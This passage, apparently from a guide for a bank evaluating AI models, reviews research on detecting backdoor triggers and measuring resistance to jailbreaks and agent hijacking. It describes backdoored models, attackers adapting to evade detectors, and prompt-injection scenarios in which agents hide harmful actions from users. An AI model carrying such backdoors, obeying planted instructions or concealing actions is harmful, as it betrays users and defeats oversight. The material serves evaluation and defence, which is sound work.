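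Hughes and colleagues tested how well a defender can find a backdoor's trigger with the weights and a known objective, but without the training data or a clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matched clean ones. The method that worked best was simple. They mixed the real trigger into a pool of about 24,000 random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated search methods found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

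The result of 14 of 28 is a best case in one respect, because a real tester can't add the trigger to the list. If the trigger were a single token, the bank could solve this by trying the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases, which is too many to search in practice. Such a search would also miss a backdoor that responds to a topic. Some of the failures, however, involved backdoors that barely worked, which would matter less to a buyer.

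A high-scoring candidate isn't proof of a backdoor. One model was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens tested made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking meant very little. The bank would have good reason to reject such a model whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

All of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed in November that this isn't always necessary. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much fine-tuning changed the way the model reads that token. Much of this change has nothing to do with backdoors. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean models with the same base, the rankings had a correlation of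 0.78. The method therefore expresses each token's score as the number of standard deviations above its average in a handful of clean fine-tuned models, and picks the token with the highest result.

In one example, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with wrong answers that users suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, and a tester could work out the rest of the phrase from that. Khilar committed to a written procedure before creating the test triggers, which rules out tuning it to the results. The procedure then recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary cases.

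When the attacker knew the method and adapted to it, the method found none of the 16 backdoors. The adaptation broke some of them, but at least eight still worked every time. The method is therefore a decent check for backdoors left by careless attackers, or by someone who unknowingly fine-tuned a model on poisoned data. A clean result is almost no evidence against a backdoor planted by an attacker who has read the paper.

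The 14 successes come from two small models and an artificial task. Khilar makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters, and cites other work in which the AUROC of a different kind of weight analysis fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The bank would also need a base model it trusts. It could use the method on a customised version of a well-known model, but not on an original release, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

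Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker can build backdoors into certain kinds of network that no efficient test of the weights can find. Most of the proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, and all assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the training data may be easier to catch, because a tester may be able to reconstruct a trigger that a model can learn from examples. A supplier controls its own weights, so the proofs are more relevant if the bank distrusts the supplier than if it worries about poisoned web pages.

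### What a bank can test through an API

The bank can test the API candidate only through text. Hasan and Hossain fed a model's output back to it as the next input, up to ten times, so that the conversation would drift towards what the model learned in fine-tuning. Starting from 20 everyday prompts, this method triggered a backdoor in five of six backdoored models. Repeating the same prompt worked in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

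A single starting prompt found a backdoor only 19.2% of the time, so the tester needs several. The method was correct in 92% of the cases it flagged. But all six models had backdoors, so the bank can't infer from this how often the method would flag a clean one. The planted backdoors were also easy to recognise because each printed openly malicious text. A reply that is only slightly wrong would be much harder to spot.

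### What an alarm or a clean scan means

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general,

P(backdoor | alarm) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

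where p is the share of models with a backdoor, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate.

Nobody knows the real value of p, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. If the bank had reason to think that 1 in 10 models from a certain source had a backdoor, it could expect 91% of the alarms on those models to be correct. Evidence about a model's origin therefore affects how seriously the bank should take an alarm.

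If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that good, its makers would have to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The Haystack scanner was tested on only 13. However, it also returns a candidate trigger that the bank can try out, which makes a false alarm much easier to deal with than if the scanner returned only a score.

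After a clean scan, the chance that a model has a backdoor depends mostly on the detection rate. In the table, the share of backdoored models is fixed at 1 in 1,000 and the false positive rate at 1%.

| Detection rate for this kind of backdoor | Share of alarms that are correct | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1 in 1,100 |
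| 0% | 0% | 1 in 990 |

If a scan detects 90% of backdoors, a clean result cuts the risk to about a tenth of what it was. Khilar's method had a 0% detection rate against an attacker who adapted to it, and at that rate a clean result leaves the risk unchanged. The bank can't tell which rate applies to its model, because the rate depends on how an attacker planted a backdoor that the bank hasn't found.

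If a Haystack scan finds nothing, the bank's model probably doesn't have a backdoor like the ones in the test, which had a short fixed trigger, a predictable effect and many examples in the training set. The result is only weak evidence against backdoors that respond to a topic or a date, or that were planted by an attacker who prepared for the scanner. The scan is still worth running because it can catch the simpler cases.

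The bank can also limit the damage from a backdoor that it fails to find. *SilentCall* proposes defences that inspect an agent's tool calls. If the bank allows its assistant to send account data only to approved addresses, the restriction works whether the instruction to send data elsewhere came from a customer's email or from the weights.

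## Tests with a fixed set of attacks or altered inputs

The bank needs only API access to send test inputs to either candidate and score the responses. Testers usually give every model the same inputs twice, once plain and once with an attack or alteration, and score the difference between the responses.

Suppose the bank has 200 old customer emails and knows which department each one belongs to. A model sorts 180 of the originals correctly, but only 168 after the testers add spelling mistakes, so its accuracy falls by six percentage points. The emails are otherwise identical, so no other difference between the two batches can explain the drop. The net loss of 12 emails could combine 16 that the model newly got wrong with four that it newly got right, so a good test report includes both counts.

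### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons applies this design to jailbreaks with its Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe responses under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) published the first results, from version 0.5 of the benchmark, in *AILuminate Security*. They took 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm and used software to rewrite each one with every attack tactic in the set, including role play, misdirection and translation. A single language model with written instructions judged the responses to both the plain and the rewritten prompts.

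The 39 text models gave safe responses to 79.89% of the plain prompts and 60.07% of the rewritten ones, an average fall of about 19.8 points. For five systems that take images as well as text, the rate fell by 25.27 points, from 83.25% to 57.98%, although that test used only two tactics. MLCommons also converts the scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 of the 39 text models dropped one grade and six dropped two.

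MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades models relative to a reference model, so the grades are easy to misread. Under its band limits, a model graded Good can give unsafe responses to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts.

The two versions tested different sets of models, so the smaller average gap in version 1.0, 7.57 points, doesn't show that models became more resistant. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons also promised a more accurate judge and a wider range of attacks for version 1.0, and either could change the gap.

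An unsafe model can have a small gap between its safety scores with and without an attack. Suppose model A responds safely to 98% of plain prompts and 78% of attacked ones, while model B responds safely to 55% and 50%. B's gap is only 5 points and A's is 20, but B is far less safe in both conditions. The version 0.5 results include a real example, though it compares types of harm rather than models. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.41 points, but the lowest safety score both before the attack (59.28%) and after it (52.87%). Hate had the largest gap, 25.71 points, but scored higher than sexual content under attack (63.19%), so a buyer who saw only the gaps would wrongly take hate to be the weaker category.

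The gap also depends on which tactics the testers include, because the benchmark gives each tactic equal weight. The two most effective tactics had a large impact and the least effective had almost none, so adding more weak tactics would shrink the gap without any change in the models. All but one tactic made at least one model safer, perhaps because the rewritten prompts confused it. One tactic worked every time on one image system and never on another.

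The judge in version 0.5 was also quite inaccurate. On a test set of 921 items, which Goel and colleagues had rewritten with the attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe. If those rates held in the benchmark itself, the measured share of unsafe responses would be

measured = 0.297 + 0.532 × true

The measured share of unsafe responses under attack was 39.9%, which would put the true share at about 19%. The same formula can't be right for the plain prompts, because it implies that even a perfectly safe model would score 29.7% unsafe, and the measured average was 20.1%. The judge was therefore probably more accurate on plain prompts than on attacked ones, and some of the 19.81-point fall may come from extra false alarms. The size of this effect is unknown because the 921 items may not resemble the benchmark's responses. Goel and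 colleagues say that this accuracy would be unacceptable for version 1.0 but that the judge was stable enough for grading. Using it to rank models is reasonable, since the same judge also scored the reference model, but that doesn't make the size of the gap reliable.

MLCommons didn't name the models in version 0.5 or publish the attacks, so the bank couldn't have looked up the model it was considering. Goel and colleagues also say their grades don't measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

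### AgentDojo's three measures

The Resilience Gap concerns harmful answers to a user's prompts, but a test of agent hijacking is more relevant to the bank's email assistant. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests for hijacking in a simulated office, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark covers email and calendars, banking, travel and team chat, and now has more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's task. It places the attacker's instructions in realistic content, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated accounts, for example whether money moved, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

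AgentDojo has three measures:

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- Targeted attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's specific goal.

The original 2024 scores, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, show why a buyer needs all three.

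| Model | Utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

Command-R+ looks the safest in the last column, but it completed only a quarter of its users' tasks and probably couldn't have carried out many of the attacker's tasks either. AgentDojo can check this by giving an agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Comparing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o is more informative, because they were about equally useful and the attacks worked four times as often on GPT-4o.

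These models are now old, and AgentDojo's standard attacks rarely work on strong new ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), it never succeeded against two current models on the banking tasks. That test used only 20 pairs of tasks per condition, so a model with a true attack success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks.

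The *aiAuthZ* test also included a gateway that checks each tool call against a strict list of approved actions. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes, so the models sometimes followed the planted instructions. It also reduced utility from 100% to 80% on both models by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. If the bank lets its assistant send account data only to approved addresses, it should expect the restriction to block some legitimate requests.

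Other defences can cost much more. A filter called PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero in *AutoDojo*, but utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards on 32 tasks and 64 attacked runs:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 64) | User tasks completed without an attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1, a guard model | 4 | 13 |
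| S2, another guard model | 2 | 22 |

The S2 guard stopped more attacks than S1 and reduced the number of completed tasks by only one, so a guard can stop attacks without a large loss of utility. A simpler guard that looks for fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, down from 42 with no guard. Only utility under attack measures whether a customer whose email contains a planted instruction still gets a reply.

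Small changes to the set-up can also affect the scores. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), researchers renamed a tool without changing what the attacker could do. Utility fell by 5.36 points on tasks that needed the tool and rose by 5.24 points on tasks that didn't, while attack success hardly changed. They call the effect on utility suggestive rather than established. Still, the bank shouldn't choose between two models because one scores five points higher for utility on AgentDojo.

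An average attack success rate can hide how often attacks succeed on the tasks that matter most to a buyer. NIST lists this among the lessons from CAISI's early hijacking experiments, and suggests looking at the success rate for each task as well as overall. The bank would care much more about a 10% success rate if the successful attacks all made payments than if they all changed calendar entries.

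A supplier can also train a model for the benchmark. In *CorrGRPO*, a three-billion-parameter model completed 28.57% of held-out AgentDojo tasks before training on other cases from the benchmark and 95.24% afterwards. This is one reason to ask whether a model has seen the test material.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Some tests leave out the plain version of each prompt and report only how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models, and uses the contests as a source of attacks for its benchmarks. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse break within one attempt. These are the figures for three models from November 2026:

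| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of success after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. But a success rate of 1.4% could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that one attack in 70 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who knows the right attack needs only one attempt, while one who doesn't could repeat the others forever without success. The average is the same in both cases, and it also leaves out the resources each attempt requires.

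The result also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's, because contestants can change their approach as they go.

The tracker has a separate benchmark for hijacked email, and the company's contest on hidden instructions is also relevant. Gray Swan reports that attack success rates in that contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate for the harmful action alone could have been higher.

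A model can also achieve a low break rate by refusing too much. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells model testing, deals with this. The company writes four versions of requests on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model fails if it refuses a legitimate request or helps an attacker.

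In September 2026, Scale AI also tested six models with a fixed set of 1,849 single prompts about cyberattacks. The worst, an open-weight model, gave help that was specific enough to use in an attack for 44% of the prompts. All the closed models stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. This is a company's account of its own test, but the difference is large enough to give the bank a good reason to test the open-weight candidate together with any filters the bank plans to add.

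Attack success rates on single messages can be a poor guide to those in longer conversations. Cisco (2026) compared the two rates for the same models. The difference ranged from 34.74 percentage points in one direction, for Nova Lite, to 55.25 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro. If a supplier reports only single-message results, the bank can't infer from them how well the model resists attacks over several turns.

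### Robust accuracy and certified radius

Researchers can define resilience precisely for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. The bank might use a classifier to read photographed cheques, and a fraudster might alter a few pixels so that the model misreads the amount.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration up to a stated size, ε. Testers cannot try every alteration to an image, so they run an attack that searches for one that makes the model misclassify it. The attack can miss such an alteration, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the real robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower the measured figure.

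A certified radius works the other way round. It is a distance within which a mathematical proof rules out any change to the classifier's answer. One common way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing:

1. Add random noise to every pixel of the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and run the classifier.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each label comes up.
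3. Give the most common label as the answer.

Let a be the probability of the most common label and b the probability of the runner-up. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the noisy copies shift by the same distance. The properties of the normal distribution limit how much this can change the votes. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − d/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + d/σ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer is safe until the two probabilities meet, so the certified radius is

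R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

With σ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816), or about 0.64.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes a single value could move it by 64% of its full range without changing the answer. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes them all equally, a distance of 0.64 allows each to move by less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A certificate that sounds strong may therefore cover only changes that nobody could see, and it doesn't cover a rotated or badly lit photo if the pixel changes exceed the certified distance.

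Testers can combine the two approaches. Suppose the smoothed classifier still reads 750 of 1,000 cheques correctly under an attack limited to a distance of 0.5, and it reads 600 correctly with a certified radius above 0.5. Its real robust accuracy at that distance is then between 60% and 75%.

Testers can only estimate a and b by sampling, so a certificate requires many runs for each image and holds only with a stated level of confidence. More noise allows a larger radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed version, so the bank would have to use that version in its product as well as in the test.

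Letters in an email don't have small numerical distances between them, so the bank would have to define the permitted changes another way, such as one wrong letter. An email of 1,000 letters has 25,000 versions with exactly one wrong letter, and a fast classifier could check them all. There are about 312 million versions with exactly two wrong letters, so the bank would have to go back to searching for failures instead of checking every version.

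### Consistency under ordinary variation

Most of the bank's customers aren't attackers, but they ask for the same thing in many different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models consistently give correct answers to questions that are easy for people. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four questions, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but have changed names, reordered clauses or a different picture. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

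A model's ordinary score is its share of correct answers on a single try. For the stricter score, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a group, drawn from the six runs, would all be correct. If c of the six runs on a question were correct, the chance for that question is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. They multiplied the four results in each group and averaged over the groups. This is a harsh test. A question with five correct runs out of six gets 5/15, so a single slip in the 24 runs for a group cuts the group's score from 1 to a third.

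| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Opus refused 1.6% of the time, which explains part of the difference. Counting its refusals as correct would raise its score on the second measure to 67.4%.

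If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly, it would have got all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right on only some runs. The bank can find the first kind of error by testing each email once, and can then send similar emails to a person. It has to test the same email several times to find the second kind.

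Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than the bank should expect on everyday questions. On the original questions, a single person was right only 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The researchers didn't test whether the same person would answer consistently.

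Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% for groups with text alone and 64% to 89% for groups with images. The text-only scores are more relevant to an assistant that reads only the text of an email, and the image scores to one that also has to read photographed cheques.

The bank could use the same design with its own material by rewording each of 100 typical emails in three ways and running all 400 emails several times. It should use the settings it intends to pay for. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its stricter score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% overall, and from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

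## Tests in which the attacker adapts

An attacker whose first email fails to hijack the bank's assistant can reword it and try again. Fixed tests don't cover this, so some testers have people or software keep changing an attack until it works, and record how much effort that takes.

A model can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one, because suppliers patch the attacks that circulate widely. A benchmark made of old attacks then mostly measures how well suppliers have patched them. A real attacker needs only one input that the supplier didn't foresee, and can use each refusal to help find it. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attacks written for one model hijacked it 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

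Testers measure an attacker's effort in attempts, hours of expert work, computing or money. The usual measure, the success rate within a fixed number of attempts, treats all attacks as equally demanding. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues object that the computing an attack needs can vary by orders of magnitude, and propose counting the arithmetic operations it uses. This seems fairer when software runs the attack, but it leaves out the time a person spends thinking up a good one.

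### Attempts

Repeating an attack is different from adapting it. When CAISI ran five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all of the attacks would have worked within 25 attempts. Some evidently kept failing, and an attacker would gain more from changing those attacks than from repeating them again.

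Public contests are one way to collect new ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the hijacking contest that CAISI helped to analyse. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, with at least one success against each of the 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Participants could see the agent's response and revise the attack before asking for a verdict.

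Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate (0.5% of attempts), but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest (8.5%), and at least one succeeded in every scenario. A bank that faces persistent attackers should consider the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeds as well as the share of attempts that succeed.

Both rates mostly leave out harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in 23.7% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Counting every harmful action therefore narrows the gap between the two models from seventeenfold to about eightfold. The rates of harmful action are probably more useful to the bank, because it would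 mind an unauthorised payment even if the assistant mentioned it afterwards.

The bank could see higher or lower rates. Participants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could read the conversation leading up to it, which a stranger usually can't. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But attackers couldn't follow up over several turns. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the ranking.

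After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If the bank tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones, the model will probably score well whether or not it is hard to break. Attacks that have beaten the strongest models make a much better test set.

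The 13 models are now old, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest through August 2026. CAISI considers such contests particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack models and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find one for the older model and over seven hours for the newer model.

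The experts broke the older model with a publicly known attack, but had to develop a new one for the newer model. So part of the 40-fold difference comes from whether a ready-made attack existed. The difference is still useful to know, because most attackers will try ready-made attacks first. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

Xander Davies of UK AISI reported in a talk that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). He also reported that recent models from different suppliers took from 30 minutes to five hours. A supplier that quotes a time to jailbreak should therefore say which requests it applies to. A long time for bioweapons is weak evidence of how well the bank's chatbot would resist a request for help with fraud.

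Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill, and his colleagues developed more sophisticated attacks each time suppliers improved their defences. An hour of their work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2023, so the figures may understate how much the defences have improved. Even so, UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by then.

UK AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Scores on a science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This figure comes from an earlier agent contest, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), not from the expert times. Dziemian and colleagues got a similar result in their contest, a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which was too weak to rule out chance with so few models.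 UK AISI and Davies attribute the large improvements mainly to the money and work that suppliers put into safeguards. The bank therefore can't rely on a model's general test scores in place of security tests.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, published a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by how much it costs to break them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role play, encoded text and invented earlier messages in which the model complies. They adapted most of these from public sources. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers then ran these attacks on four models through the suppliers' APIs.

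A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal in some domain (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that were (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
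| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above an estimated $14,000 |

For the first two models, the cost is the money spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker can stop after finding one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time. This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and, if it works on at least half of them, continues to 103 requests to make sure that it is reliable. The expected cost is

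cost = c × [8 + 95s] × (N / W) × D

where c is the average price of an attempt, s the share of candidates that pass the first check, N the number of candidates, W the number expected to pass both checks, and D a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first check, and 20 out of 1,000 pass both. The attacker then makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about $64. If D is 1.5, the estimate becomes $96.

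The correction D rises when the successful jailbreaks share techniques. For example, if one jailbreak uses techniques W, X and Y and another uses X, Y and Z, they share two of four techniques, and D is 1.5. The rationale is that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That makes sense for the supplier, since a single patch might block all ten versions. But an attacker who picks candidates at random finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar, so it's not obvious that D belongs in an estimate of the attacker's costs.

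The two estimates differ on where Grok 4.5 is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the simple average, which makes cyber the cheapest domain to break, at $24. Under the longer formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemical weapons is the cheapest, at $102.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the costs. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, but an attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The costs also depend on API prices. If a supplier doubled its prices, its model would look twice as expensive to break, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

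The $14,000 figure was calculated differently because no jailbreak succeeded. Timm and colleagues replaced W with 3, the highest number of successes still reasonably compatible with seeing none. The result was $14,200 for all 12 pairs of model and domain where the random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test and can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible attack combinations could still work, which is over 300,000.

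The judge may also have missed some successful attacks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older version of Grok. Still, the zero counts for biology jailbreaks are weaker evidence than the other zero counts. The labelled sample contained no real jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown.

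Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the judge missed jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models. They also say that the dollar amounts assume an attacker who has their software, and that a model with no universal jailbreak isn't certified as secure. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The leaderboard's most important caveat is that it leaves out attacks that observe a model's responses and adjust, because running such a search for every request would have cost too much. It therefore prices a fixed set of attacks, and its attacker adapts only by dropping candidates that fail. Grok's and Gemini's results are still clear evidence of weak safeguards. The other two models resist common jailbreaks, but a skilled attacker might still break them. None of the tests involved hijacking, so the results are relevant to a public chatbot, if the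 bank opens one, but not to the email reader.

### No successes in 720 attempts

A supplier may also show the bank a hijacking test in which no attack worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of the rival product Codex.

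An attack that fails in every test attempt may still have a nonzero success rate. If a share p of attempts would succeed, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3/n. For 720 attempts, it is about 0.4%.

But the attempts weren't independent, since each scenario appeared ten times. If a model recognises a planted instruction once, it will probably recognise it the other nine times as well. The bank wants to know how many new scenarios would break the agent, and for that question the test has only 72 data points. If they were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will face, the upper bound would be

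1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 0.041

or about 4% of scenarios, ten times the figure for attempts.

The upper bound of 4% holds only if ten runs are enough to expose a vulnerable scenario. An attack that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing in all ten runs. For scenarios like that, the upper bound is about 6%.

The scenarios weren't a random sample either, since nobody can sample attacks that criminals haven't invented yet. Anthropic says that the attacks in this test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they didn't adapt to any of the models in the results. Using an older model kept the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol from depending on attacks tailored to one of the tested models, but it also meant that the test measured how well old attacks carry over to new models.

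The bank also learns little about the classifier from the test. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that an attack aimed specifically at Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, in sets of only five runs. This is compatible with the 4% bound, which limits the share of scenarios that break, not how reliably an attack works once someone has found it.

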